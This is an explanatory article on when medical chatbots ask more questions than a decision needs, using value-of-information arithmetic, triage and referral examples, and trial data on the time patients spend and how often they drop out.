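# Over-Questioning by Medical Chatbots: When More Detail Does Not Change the Decision

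## What over-questioning is, and which medical decisions need little detail

Medical chatbots are language models that talk with patients, often before the patient has seen a doctor or nurse. Hospitals and researchers have tried using them to suggest a department, judge how urgent a complaint is, propose a diagnosis and take a medical history. Each of these tasks requires asking questions and, at some point, stopping. Over-questioning means continuing to ask when no plausible answer would change the chatbot's decision enough to justify the question.

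*Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) includes an example exchange that the researchers gave to the physicians who labelled their data. A patient reports a sore throat and an occasional cough. The model asks about fever and about feeling unwell anywhere else. The patient has neither, and the model recommends the ear, nose and throat (ENT) department. The exchange is complete at that point. The model could have gone on to ask whether the throat is worse in the morning, whether spicy food sets it off, or whether anyone in the family has had throat trouble. An ENT doctor might want to know all of this, but it is hard to think of an answer that would send the patient to a different department.

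### One decision, two ways to get it wrong

After each reply, the model must either ask another question or commit to a decision. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) frames the whole consultation as a series of these choices, with a limited number of questions. Over-questioning means committing too late. The opposite error, premature closure, is committing before gathering the information the decision needs.

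Premature closure is the older idea and comes from research on human clinicians. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review, describes it as accepting a diagnosis without sufficient information, for instance because a feature of the case is convincing but not decisive. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* calls it the most common cognitive error among physicians, citing earlier studies. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, apply the term to language models and widen it to "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty". Their definition includes complying with an unsafe instruction and picking an option in a multiple-choice question that has no right answer. Asking the patient another question would not prevent either of these, so the definition covers more than stopping too early.

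A model can make both errors in one conversation. Liu and colleagues print a second dialogue, in which a simulated patient reports two weeks of chest tightness and palpitations when walking. The doctor model asks whether activity brings it on, then about fever, cough and chest pain, then about high blood pressure and heart trouble, then about heart disease in the family. The case record also notes that the attacks had become more frequent over the previous three days. The patient does not volunteer this and the model never asks. Chest tightness on exertion already points to cardiology, and the father's coronary disease only points there harder. Attacks that are becoming more frequent are a red flag, a sign of a rare but dangerous condition that calls for urgent care, and could turn a routine appointment into an emergency visit. (The physician who reviewed the simulated dialogues for Liu and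 colleagues was kinder to the doctor model. The physician found its questions relevant overall, and put the missing detail down to the simulated patient, which had not volunteered it.)

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) strictly defines when a model has enough information. It describes a problem as a set of variables, some known and some not, with rules that link them. The target is settled once every situation compatible with the known facts gives the same value for it. In a guessing game, for example, a player who knows only that an animal can swim should keep asking, because it might be a penguin or a dolphin. A set of unknown variables is sufficient if learning their values would settle the target whatever those values turned out to be. The size of the smallest sufficient set, called *k*, measures how much information is missing.

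This *k* is a worst case. With shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle still possible, telling all four apart takes three questions (gills, eggs, feathers), but if the animal is a shark, the question about gills is enough. Patients also differ in how many questions they need, which is a reason to distrust any fixed quota.

How much detail is enough also depends on what is being decided. The sore throat described above could be a cold, tonsillitis or laryngitis, so the diagnosis is far from settled, but all three can lead to ENT. Choosing a department is a coarse decision, meaning a choice among a few broad actions where many diagnoses lead to the same action. Even coarse decisions will rarely meet the strict condition in real medicine, because the facts are nearly always compatible with some rare disease that belongs elsewhere. The definition of over-questioning therefore refers to plausible answers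 and to whether a question's benefit justifies the burden of asking it. A question's decision value is the expected reduction in loss from hearing its answer before deciding, which is zero if no answer would change the choice.

Over-questioning is easy to confuse with some related faults. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of online consultations, marks a doctor model down for repeated questioning, or asking about a fact the patient clearly stated earlier, unless something new could have changed it. That is a failure to keep track of the conversation, and a model can over-question without repeating itself. *LHAW* (2026), which concerns long tasks outside medicine, puts three faults under "over-clarification": repeating a question, asking for something already in the instructions, and asking too many questions for the improvement they bring. Only the third is close to over-questioning as defined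 here.

### Four tasks and the detail each one needs

*Outpatient referral* means choosing the hospital department that a patient should visit. *PIORS* (2024), for example, puts a language model in the role of a reception nurse who gathers the necessary information and assigns a department. How much detail such a system needs depends on the hospital's list of departments, so the same question can be useful at one hospital and over-questioning at another. Liu and colleagues use two lists, one with 45 departments from a large specialised hospital and one with 25 from a smaller hospital. The larger hospital has a fever clinic, so the question about fever in the opening exchange could have changed the referral. The smaller hospital has no fever clinic, so the question matters less there, though a fever might still suggest the infectious disease clinic. The difference is clearer for dental problems.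 The larger hospital sends fillings and root canals to one unit and extractions to another, while the smaller one has a single dental clinic, so "my tooth hurts" is probably all the referral needs there.

*Triage* means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. In the United States, 94% of emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) defines the levels roughly as follows.

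| Level | Which patients belong there |
|---|---|
| 1 | Those who need a lifesaving intervention immediately, such as someone who has stopped breathing |
| 2 | Those at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress |
| 3 | Stable patients who will probably need more than one kind of resource |
| 4 | Stable patients who will probably need one kind |
| 5 | Stable patients who will probably need none |

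The nurse assigns a level by answering up to four questions in a fixed order: whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention, whether the situation is high-risk, how many resources the visit will take, and whether vital signs, such as heart rate and breathing rate, warrant a second look. The most urgent patients need only the first one or two questions. The association states that care should not wait for a full set of vital signs when a patient is visibly failing, so stopping to gather more information in this case is a mistake.

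For stable patients, the triage level depends on how many "resources", meaning types of test or treatment, the visit is expected to need. A blood count and an electrolyte test count as one resource because both are laboratory work, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. A physical examination, tablets and crutches do not count. Two patients with different diseases but the same expected work-up therefore get the same level, so a question that only distinguishes between the diseases does not help with triage.

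The association intends the index for experienced nurses, who can see how hard someone is breathing and feel a pulse. A text-only chatbot must ask about some of what a nurse would notice, and those extra questions are not over-questioning.

*Diagnosis* usually requires much finer distinctions. Huang and colleagues build their medical cases from decision trees in clinical guidelines and textbooks, with symptoms, risk factors and test results at the branches. A finding determines which question is relevant next, so the order of the questions matters too. Some of their trees end in a treatment, a triage decision or a follow-up recommendation instead of a diagnosis, and the detail a model needs changes accordingly.

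Tests of diagnosis have to allow for long conversations. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) gives the doctor model 20 turns and labels a case a "protocol breakdown" if the model has produced no usable diagnosis by then. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) separately checks whether the dialogue gathered enough information to support the later decisions, which helps to distinguish poor history-taking from poor reasoning about a good history.

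*Taking a history for a later doctor*, or pre-consultation, is different because the model gathers information for someone else's decision. *Format Inertia* (2025) sets the rule that each question should draw out new information that the diagnosis requires. In one of its examples, a question breaks this rule at turn 10, after the patient has already described the headache's location, onset, character and accompanying symptoms. The rule is sensible for pre-consultation but would be too lenient for referral, where a question can bring out new and diagnostically useful information without changing which department the patient should see.

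Psychiatric intake is an extreme example of a medical history that needs detail. *Adaptive Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Field Recovery* (Gui, Zandi and colleagues, 2026) uses a bank of 655 questions, reduced from 812 raw items used by a large psychiatry department. The questions cover psychiatric and medical history, substance use, family history, social context and risk. A model picks questions from this bank for at most 20 turns and tries to establish ten yes-or-no facts about the patient. The purpose of intake is to produce a detailed record, which may go to clinicians who were not present and cannot recover the context. A missed question can also mean missed suicidal thoughts. Questions about family history, which are unnecessary for a sore throat, are therefore routine in psychiatric intake.

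Gui and colleagues maximise the expected share of the ten facts that the interview recovers correctly, so each fact counts for a tenth of the score whatever a clinician later does with it. Liu and colleagues maximise the chance that the final department is the right one, so an answer counts only if it helps to identify that department. Neither formula penalises asking a question. Gui and colleagues limit questioning to 20 turns, and their interviews also end once all ten facts are collected. Intake therefore has a stopping point too, though it comes much later than in department selection. With 655 questions to choose from, a model could easily use its turns on reasonable questions that recover none of the ten facts.

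### Why hospitals in China became a main setting

In many countries, patients need a general practitioner's referral to see a specialist. *Detecting Undifferentiation of Tertiary and County Hospitals in China* lists Australia, Canada, Italy, Norway and the United Kingdom among them. In China, patients can go straight to a large hospital and choose a department themselves. *Whither the roads lead to?* notes that they have more freedom to choose a provider than patients in most other systems, and that major hospitals have reasons to compete for them. As a result, people take colds to hospitals meant for critical cases, according to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Patient-Centered Outpatient Process Optimization System Based on Intelligent Guidance*. The hospital in their report had more than five million outpatient visits in 2019.

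Nurses at guidance desks have traditionally helped these patients find the right department, but online booking let many patients bypass the desk. In 2015 the Chinese government told the largest hospitals to handle at least half of their visits by appointment by the end of 2017, according to Xie, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *The Use of Smartphone-Based Triage*. Patients then had to choose for themselves from lists that grew longer as departments subdivided. A wrong choice can waste time and delay treatment, according to *Evolution of the “Internet Plus Health Care” Mode Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. The hospital that Xie and colleagues studied, a women's and children's centre in Guangzhou, introduced a symptom app in October 2018, before language models were used for this job. The app sent patients with a confirmed disease directly to a department and asked the others a series of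 questions first.

The setting also suits research because the answer is one name from a fixed list, so physicians can label cases and a program can score answers. Since the department is the whole output, it is unusually easy to check whether another question could have changed it. The department lists will not transfer to countries where general practitioners sort patients. There, the nearest coarse decision is more likely to be how soon a patient needs care, and from whom.

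### Simulated patients and turns

Most of this research uses simulated patients instead of live ones. A simulated patient is a language model that plays a patient from a written case record. Liu and colleagues give theirs a role and four parts of the record (the main complaint, the history of the present illness, past medical history and family history) and tell it to answer questions from a second model, which plays the doctor. A turn is one question from the doctor model and one reply from the patient model. In their outpatient referral benchmark, the doctor model also names its current choice of department at every turn, so researchers can track the choice as the answers come in.

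Counting turns is simple but slightly misleading. "Do you have a fever or feel unwell in other parts of your body?" counts as one turn but contains at least two questions. A model can keep its turn count low by putting several questions in each message, which may not be easier for the patient.

Simulation lets researchers present the same patient to many systems, with the right answer known in advance, and vary the patient's manner. Gui and colleagues make their simulated patients forthcoming or guarded, and talkative or concise, while keeping the underlying facts fixed. A guarded patient may put off a question or half-answer it before answering fully, so it can be sound practice for the model to ask again.

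A simulated patient may make things up, so Gui and colleagues read the transcripts for invented or contradictory facts. Liu and colleagues had a physician compare the simulated dialogues with their case records turn by turn, and also had three physicians play patients for comparison. Huang and colleagues avoid much of the problem in their structured tasks, where the model names a variable and an oracle returns its value, so vague replies can't obscure whether the model asked for the right thing.

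Simulated patients pose a further problem for studying over-questioning. The patient prompt that Liu and colleagues print contains nothing about getting tired, losing patience or closing the app. It does contain a family history, so a question about the family always gets a quick, useful-looking answer. A test built this way can show whether an extra question improved the decision, but not how much it would burden a real patient.

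## Working out whether an answer could change the decision

Take the patient with the sore throat and cough again, before the model has asked anything. Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to the patient belonging in ENT and 30% to respiratory medicine. It can refer the patient now or ask a question first.

Ronald Howard's paper *Information Value Theory* (1966) gave a general method for choices like this. Howard imagined a company bidding for a construction contract and asked how much it should pay to learn the lowest rival bid. That information is worth the difference between what the company would earn on average if it saw the rival bid before choosing its own and what it would earn on average without seeing it. The information is therefore worth nothing if the company would bid the same either way.

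Applying this to patients requires a penalty for each mistake and each question. Suppose a wrong referral has a penalty of 1 and a question has a penalty of 0.02, so a patient would answer up to 50 questions to avoid a wrong referral that would otherwise be certain. All the figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and the real penalty for a question depends on things like how many patients give up and leave.

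### Two questions for the same patient

If the model sends every patient like this one to ENT, 30 out of 100 end up in the wrong department. The expected loss, meaning the average loss per patient, is 0.30.

Now suppose the model first asks about breathlessness, and 80% of respiratory patients would answer yes but only 10% of throat patients would. Of 100 patients, 31 say yes (24 respiratory and 7 throat) and 69 say no (6 respiratory and 63 throat). The model does best by sending those who say yes to respiratory medicine and those who say no to ENT, which misplaces 7 + 6 = 13 patients. The expected loss falls from 0.30 to 0.13, so the question has a decision value of 0.17. Subtracting the 0.02 penalty for asking leaves a net gain of 0.15.

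Suppose the model asks instead whether the symptoms have lasted longer than three days, and 60% of respiratory patients and 40% of throat patients say yes. Then 46 patients say yes (18 respiratory and 28 throat) and 54 say no (12 respiratory and 42 throat). Throat patients are the majority in both groups, so the model refers everyone to ENT. That still sends 18 + 12 = 30 patients to the wrong place, so the decision value is zero. A yes raises the chance of a respiratory problem to 39% and a no lowers it to 22%, but neither figure passes 50%.

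In symbols, with *d* for a department, *a* for a possible answer and *L*(*d*) for the loss from choosing *d*:

decision value = min*ᵈ* E[*L*(*d*)] − Σₐ P(*a*) · min*ᵈ* E[*L*(*d*) | *a*]

The first term is the expected loss of the best choice now. The second is the expected loss of the best choice after each answer, averaged over the possible answers. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the same formula, stated in gains instead of losses, to control when a language model asks a question. Their system estimates the value of several candidate questions, subtracts a penalty for asking each one, and asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive. Otherwise, it stops and decides.

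Decision value is never negative if the model handles the answer correctly. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a model that updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and has the same options before and after the answer. Roughly, the model could always ignore the answer and keep its original choice, so, leaving aside the time and effort of asking, an answer can't make the outcome worse on average. Under these conditions, that time and effort are the only reason not to ask.

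According to the University of Illinois' *ECE 307* course notes, the value of perfect information is an upper bound on the value of any partial information. In the example, knowing the right department for certain would remove the whole expected loss of 0.30. No set of questions can be worth more than that, so no plan that averages more than 15 questions can be worthwhile. Once the probability of the less likely department drops below 2%, even a perfect question would add more loss than it could remove. A builder can run this check without having a particular question in mind.

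An answer can occasionally matter even if it gives the model no information about the illness. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a paper on assistants that act for people, lists three things an answer might change: the assistant's beliefs, what it has permission to do, and the value of the available actions. An answer that changes none of them is not worth asking for. "Shall I book you in for this afternoon?" may therefore be a good question even though the answer doesn't help with diagnosis.

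### Why information gain is a poor substitute

Many systems score questions by how much uncertainty they remove. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The sum runs over the possibilities, each with its probability *p*. Certainty has an entropy of 0 bits and an even choice between two departments has an entropy of 1 bit. The 70/30 split comes to 0.88 bits. Information gain is the expected fall in entropy:

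information gain = *H*(now) − Σₐ P(*a*) · *H*(after *a*)

The breathlessness question gains about 0.35 bits and the duration question about 0.024. Both measures put breathlessness first, but information gain is a poor guide to when the model should stop. Any question with some bearing on the department has a positive information gain, so a model that keeps asking while there is something left to learn will go on for a very long time.

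The problem gets worse if the model measures entropy over diagnoses. If a patient is equally likely to have tonsillitis or laryngitis, a question that tells the two apart perfectly provides one bit of information about the diagnosis but doesn't help with the referral, because ENT treats both. The same thing can happen in the main example if the 70% is split into 35% tonsillitis and 35% laryngitis, and the model asks whether the patient has lost their voice. Suppose everyone with laryngitis answers yes, everyone with tonsillitis answers no, and respiratory patients split evenly. The question has zero decision value, but it gains 0.70 bits about the diagnosis, twice as much as the breathlessness question, so a model that ranks by information gain would ask it first.

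Measuring entropy over departments fixes this problem, since losing one's voice doesn't help identify the right department here. *CLAIM* (2026), a method for choosing clarifying questions, picks the question with the highest information gain, calculating entropy over groups of candidate answers that mean the same thing. If those candidates name departments, tonsillitis and laryngitis fall into one group automatically. However, the question about duration would still score 0.024 bits, and a wrong referral that wastes a morning would still count the same as one that causes a death.

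Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure matters by building two versions of a system that could question a simulated user before answering ambiguous general-knowledge queries. One version used decision value, weighing the expected improvement in the answer against the burden on the user, and the other weighed information gain against the same burden. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly old model, the decision-value version reached its best score of 0.55 (out of 1) after an average of 5.6 questions. The information-gain version asked up to about 9 questions and never scored above 0.54. The scores were nearly the same, so the more important difference is the number of questions. The task was not medical, but the mechanism is the same as in the voice example.

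Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain equals decision value when a system outputs a set of probabilities and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. A chatbot that writes up a history for a doctor is arguably closer to that situation than one that must name a department.

People make this mistake too. Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988), in *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, gave their subjects a case with made-up diseases. The patient has an 80% chance of "globoma", and otherwise has "popitis" or "flapemia". Each disease needs its own treatment. A scan is always positive for popitis, always negative for flapemia, and equally likely to be positive or negative for globoma. Many subjects wanted the scan even if it was expensive. But globoma remains the most likely disease after either result, so the treatment would be the same. If the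 two rarer diseases are equally common, the scan still provides 0.2 bits of information about which disease the patient has.

### Thresholds

When there are only two options, the calculation reduces to asking whether an answer could push a probability across a line. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, give the formula for the line:

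*p\** = *C* / (*C* + *B*)

*C* is the harm of acting when the patient doesn't have the condition, and *B* is the benefit of acting when they do. In the referral example both are 1, so the threshold for acting is 50%. If every possible answer leaves the probability on the same side of the threshold, the question cannot change the decision.

Medicine has used this idea for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the disease is too unlikely for the test to be worthwhile, and the doctor should withhold treatment. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and act on the result.

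A question is worth asking only when the chance of a respiratory problem lies between two thresholds, which differ for each question. With the penalties for asking used here, the range is about 13% to 80% for the breathlessness question and 42% to 58% for the duration question. The duration question is therefore useless at 30%, but at 45% it would be worth 0.05, more than twice its penalty. A fixed list of good and bad questions can't account for this, because a question's value depends on what the patient has already said.

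Whether an answer could change the decision also depends on how the model words the question. Pauker and Kassirer's derivation treats a test as positive or negative with fixed error rates. Many tests instead return a number or a grade, and Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that ignoring this leads to too little testing. Patients' answers often vary by degree too. Suppose the model asks "How long have you had this?" and 20% of respiratory patients, but only 5% of throat patients, say more than three weeks. That answer raises the chance of a respiratory problem to 63%, enough to change the referral. The open question has a decision value of 0.025, just enough to justify asking it, while the yes-or-no version about three days had a value of zero.

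The size of the loss matters as much as the probabilities. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), a study of when people ask for clarification, predicts that uncertainty matters most when the consequences of a mistake are serious. Decision value already accounts for this. If a nurse at the ENT desk can rebook a misdirected patient in two minutes, the loss from a wrong referral might be 0.1 instead of 1. The breathlessness question is then worth 0.017, and the model should skip it and let the nurse correct any wrong referral.

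Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that, when their simulated users could correct a wrong answer, the decision-value system used 3.6 questions and corrections in total, compared with 6.9 for the information-gain system at its most accurate. The scores were nearly equal (0.57 and 0.58).

In a higher-stakes example from Dong and colleagues, a model played a guessing game with a reward of 1 for naming an animal and 10 for naming a disease, with 0.05 deducted per question. In the disease game, the model was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions. Stopping at 90% confidence would have produced a wrong diagnosis. Under the decision-value rule, the model continued to a thirteenth question and switched to constipation. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions under the same rule, only 55% confident but right, whereas under the confidence rule it would have continued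 to seventeen. The researchers picked this single pair of games to illustrate the point, but it shows how the same rule can lead to more questions in one setting and fewer in another.

### A one-in-a-hundred emergency

Suppose that 1% of patients with some complaint have an emergency, and that the loss is 50 for missing an emergency and 2 for sending someone to the emergency department needlessly. Referring everyone routinely has an expected loss of 0.01 × 50 = 0.50, while sending everyone to the emergency department has an expected loss of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so routine referral is better without further information. A question that detects the emergency perfectly would reduce the expected loss to zero. Its decision value is therefore 0.50, which is 25 times the loss of 0.02 assigned to asking it.

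Choosing a department still requires a few quite specific questions, even though it may be a coarse decision. For chest tightness on exertion, one is whether the attacks have become more frequent. Such a question looks negligible when measured in bits, because a 1% chance has an entropy of only 0.081 bits, and even a perfect answer can't remove more than that.

Real red-flag questions are imperfect, so suppose this one catches 80% of emergencies and raises a false alarm in 10% of other patients. A patient who says yes then has only a 7.5% chance of having an emergency, but that is still above the threshold for sending them to the emergency department, 2/(2 + 50), or 3.8%. Although over nine in ten of the patients who say yes would go there needlessly, the question would still be worth 0.20, even with less information gain than the duration question.

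| Question | Information gain (bits) | Decision value | After the 0.02 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you short of breath? | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Longer than three days? | 0.024 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Have you lost your voice? | 0.70 about the diagnosis, 0 about the department | 0 | −0.02 |
| Red flag, perfect detection | 0.081 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Red flag, imperfect detection | 0.019 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Some emergencies are too rare to justify a separate question. If missing an emergency counts as a loss of 50 and asking a question as a loss of 0.02, even a perfect question is worth asking only if the emergency affects at least 1 in 2,500 patients with that complaint. A model that asks separately about ten emergencies, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000, is therefore over-questioning. A single question worded to cover all ten reliably would be worth 0.05, which is more than the loss from asking it.

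The result depends on the 50, which someone has to choose. *The threshold model revisited* criticises the original threshold model for leaving out the decision-maker's values. It also warns about double counting when a disease is defined by its outcome. If "emergency" means a patient who will come to serious harm without urgent care, the definition already includes the harm, so the builder shouldn't also discount the 50 by the chance that harm occurs. If it means a patient with a particular disease, and only some of those patients come to harm, the discount is correct. The same issue arises with severity weights in training a model.

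### Looking only one question ahead

The calculations so far assume that the model asks one question and then decides. Heckerman and colleagues call this a myopic analysis and point out that it can miss a pair of items worth observing together when no single item is worth observing alone.

Suppose three questions are each as strong as the duration question, and their answers are independent of one another once the department is known. The odds of a respiratory problem start at 3 to 7, and each yes multiplies them by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%). Reaching even odds takes a factor of 2.33. Two yeses multiply the odds by only 2.25, but three multiply them by about 3.4, which raises the chance of a respiratory problem to 59%. The three questions together can therefore change the referral, although each alone has a decision value of zero.

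The three questions are still not worth asking. Only about 11% of patients say yes to all three, and switching those patients to respiratory medicine lowers the expected loss by 0.02. The model can stop at the first no, because ENT will then remain the choice. It always asks the first question, reaches the second with 46% of patients and the third with 22%, for an average of 1.68 questions. Asking them adds about 0.034 to the expected loss, which is more than the switch saves. The plan would be worthwhile only if each question added less than about 0.012.

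One-step reasoning gives the right result here, but a small change makes it fail. If the patient mentions in the first message that the symptoms have lasted more than three days, the chance of a respiratory problem becomes 39%. One more question of the same strength could raise it to 49% at most, so under the one-step rule the model stops. Two more questions would be worth 0.043 together, with a penalty of about 0.030 for asking them if the model stops after a "no." The model should therefore continue, and the one-step rule makes it commit too early. The missed gain is 0.014, which is less than the penalty for one question.

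Checking every sequence of questions quickly becomes impossible because their number grows exponentially. Heckerman and colleagues suggest a shortcut for cases where no single item has a positive net value. Their method ranks the items by individual net value, then calculates the joint net value of the top two, the top three and so on. If any of these groups has a positive net value, the method observes the first item and starts again. In the 39% case this would find the pair, but only narrowly, because the method subtracts 0.04 for both questions whatever the first answer is.

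It's unclear how much accuracy one-step reasoning loses in practice. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Gorry in which it did not significantly reduce the accuracy of an expert system for congenital heart disease, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list one-step reasoning as a limitation of their method. It is probably a minor worry for a coarse decision with a few strong questions available, but it matters more when the evidence comes in many weak pieces.

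Another risk is that weak pieces of evidence overlap. "Has it lasted longer than three days?" and "Did it start before the weekend?" are nearly the same question on some days of the week. If three yes answers reflect the same fact, the chance of a respiratory problem should stay near 39%. A model that treats them as independent would reach 59% and send the patient to the wrong department.

### When the probabilities are wrong

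Every figure above relies on the language model's probabilities, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the true chance of a respiratory problem is 30% but the model estimates 5%. Even a yes to the breathlessness question would then raise the estimate to only 30%. No answer would change the decision, so a correct stopping rule would lead the model to refer the patient to ENT immediately. This premature closure, caused by the model's overconfidence, would give up a real gain of 0.15.

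An error in the other direction can lead to worse decisions as well as a wasted question. Suppose the model estimates a 45% chance that the patient needs respiratory medicine, when the true chance is still 30%. It now values the duration question at 0.05, so it asks it. If the patient says yes, the model's estimate rises to 55% and it picks respiratory medicine, although the true chance is 39%. Across 100 patients, it misplaces 28 throat patients who said yes and 12 respiratory patients who said no, making 40 mistakes where asking nothing would have led to 30. The guarantee that extra information won't increase mistakes fails here because it holds only for a model that gives each answer the right weight.

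Dong and colleagues found that their models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for medical diagnosis. Even so, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method beat every tuned alternative at low penalties of 0.01 to 0.05 per question. At a penalty of 0.20, however, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. With correct probabilities, asking only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty can't do worse on average than deciding at once. Unless the low score was bad luck, the model was overestimating how much its questions would help.

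One possible source of such errors is the way a system predicts patients' replies. For the medical game, Dong and colleagues' prompt has the model predict only yes or no for each disease, based on its typical presentation. A system that took these predictions literally would assume that every respiratory patient is breathless and no throat patient is. It would overvalue the breathlessness question, at 0.30 instead of 0.17, which could lead it to ask too readily. After a no, it would rule out respiratory disease completely, when the chance is still 9%.

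There is evidence that people also give too much weight to answers they went looking for. *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information* (Bastardi and Shafir, 1998) found that people seek out information that would not have affected their choice if they'd had it from the start, and then let it affect their choice. *The beguiling pursuit of more information* (2001) reports that clinicians can do the same. In one scenario, described by Princeton University, 65% of dialysis nurses who had first decided to be tested for compatibility were willing to give a relative a kidney, compared with 44% of those who knew from the start that they were suitable. These studies of people don't establish that language models behave this way, but they do suggest that a needless answer could sway a clinician who reads the transcript.

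A builder can at least repeat the calculation over a range of probabilities to find out which conclusions depend on uncertain estimates. The breathlessness question is worth asking at any probability between 13% and 80%, so it hardly matters whether the true figure is 30% or 45%. The duration question becomes worthwhile only at 42%, so a model that can't tell 30% from 45% has no good basis for either asking it or leaving it out.

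## Counting what each question costs patients and clinics

The penalty of 0.02 per question in the last section was invented. To replace it with a real figure, a builder needs to know how much each question burdens the patient and the clinic. Time is the easiest part of that burden to measure.

Some of the best timings come from PreA, a chatbot that takes a history and writes a report for a specialist to read before the appointment. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, ran a randomised trial of it with 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Patients who used PreA by themselves averaged 3.5 minutes and 9.1 turns, or about 23 seconds per turn. At that pace, a penalty of 0.02 makes a wrong referral equivalent to 19 minutes of the patient's time. Nineteen minutes seems too low, because patients at these hospitals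 waited about 34 minutes to see a doctor, and someone sent to the wrong department might have to queue again. Counting only the second wait, the penalty would be closer to 0.01.

Other chats are slower. In *A Comparative Analysis of Information Gathering by Chatbots, Questionnaires, and Humans*, Li, Tauseef and colleagues (2025) studied 45 patients at a walk-in clinic near Toronto, who typically took 10 to 15 minutes over an average of 16 turns, or 37 to 55 seconds per turn. Some of that time was spent waiting, because staff copied or typed many of the replies by hand. Patients also had to type their answers, whereas PreA accepted speech as well.

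### Patients' minutes and doctors' minutes

PreA's questions saved doctors some time. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it. Doctors spent about 11 seconds longer reading PreA's reports than the control reports, which gave only age and sex, so the net saving was a little over a minute per patient, in return for three and a half minutes of the patient's time.

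Whether answering nine questions is worth the patient's time depends on when the chat happens. A patient who answers them during a half-hour wait at the clinic loses very little. The questions are a greater burden if the patient must finish them before joining the queue.

Tao and colleagues found no significant change in waiting times, although doctors in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for doctors outside it matched by specialty, shift and job title. The researchers didn't assign doctors at random, so those who took part may have been quicker anyway.

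The trial doesn't show that nine turns is the right number, because nearly everyone who used the chatbot got about eight to ten. The developers aimed for that range because local patients and staff suggested it. The reports also contained suggested diagnoses and tests, which may account for some of the time saved. To find out how much time one more question adds or saves, a hospital would have to randomise patients between, say, five questions and nine, which none of the trials described here did.

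Clinicians also need a chance to read the patient's answers. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses, with 100 patients in Boston before their urgent care appointments. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they reported having had no chance to read the transcript or summary, so in those visits the questions took up the patient's time without informing the clinician. The patients may still have benefited, since *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) summarises interviews in which patients described using AMIE to organise what they wanted to discuss.

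Supervising a chatbot conversation can take far more staff time than reading one. A physician watched every AMIE conversation live over a video call, so each extra question also used a physician's time. Calling in staff only when the chatbot seems unsure takes less of their time. Wan and colleagues tested this approach in an outpatient reception trial published in *Nature Medicine*, using an audio chatbot called SSPEC. Its alert system checked each reply and flagged doubtful ones for a nurse to review. According to *From general to specific*, an article by the chatbot's developers, the alerts had a specificity of 99.8%, so they almost never interrupted a nurse over a sound reply.

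The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* gives the trial's results for 2,164 patients. The rate of episodes of repeated questions and answers was 3.2% with the chatbot and nurse together and 14.4% with nurses alone. Negative emotions were also less frequent, at 2.4% against 7.8%. Repetition differs from over-questioning, but these results suggest that a chatbot need not make reception more tedious. However, the alerts missed six of 40 doubtful or potentially harmful replies. The analysis also apparently ignored that the same 20 nurses rotated between the two groups, so the differences are less certain than the number of patients suggests.

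### Patients who leave and patients who tire

A patient who gives up halfway may leave with no referral, so abandonment could easily matter more than the time spent answering questions. Three trials give some idea of how often people drop out. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one of them, a trial of the chatbot P&P Care in 11 Chinese provinces. Its conversations averaged about ten turns.

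| Group | Entered | Not in the final count | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreA trial, with chatbot | 1,425 | 45 (3.2%) | Opted out or removed |
| PreA trial, no chatbot | 713 | 24 (3.4%) | Opted out or removed |
| P&P Care | 2,202 | 89 (4.0%) | 58 opted out, 31 lost their connection |
| AMIE | 114 | 14 (12.3%) | 7 protocol or patients' technical problems, 5 system failures, 2 ineligible |

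In the PreA trial, patients dropped out just as often without the chatbot as with it, so there is no sign that nine turns drove people away. For P&P Care, even if all 58 people who opted out did so mid-conversation because they were fed up with the questions, fewer than three in every thousand would have left per turn.

These drop-out counts probably understate how many patients would quit in an ordinary service, because the participants had already agreed to take part. The Boston researchers paid patients $25 each and raised this to $50 when recruitment went slowly. At the walk-in clinic, Li, Gross and colleagues (*Beyond the Waiting Room*) enrolled only about 13% of the patients seen on each shift, mainly because many felt too ill to give the extra time. People who feel too ill to join a study may also be too ill for a fifteen-question chat, and the drop-out counts don't include them.

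The counts also don't show which question people left at. A hospital with a working chatbot could easily record this, but its logs would mix patients who gave up with those who had already got what they needed.

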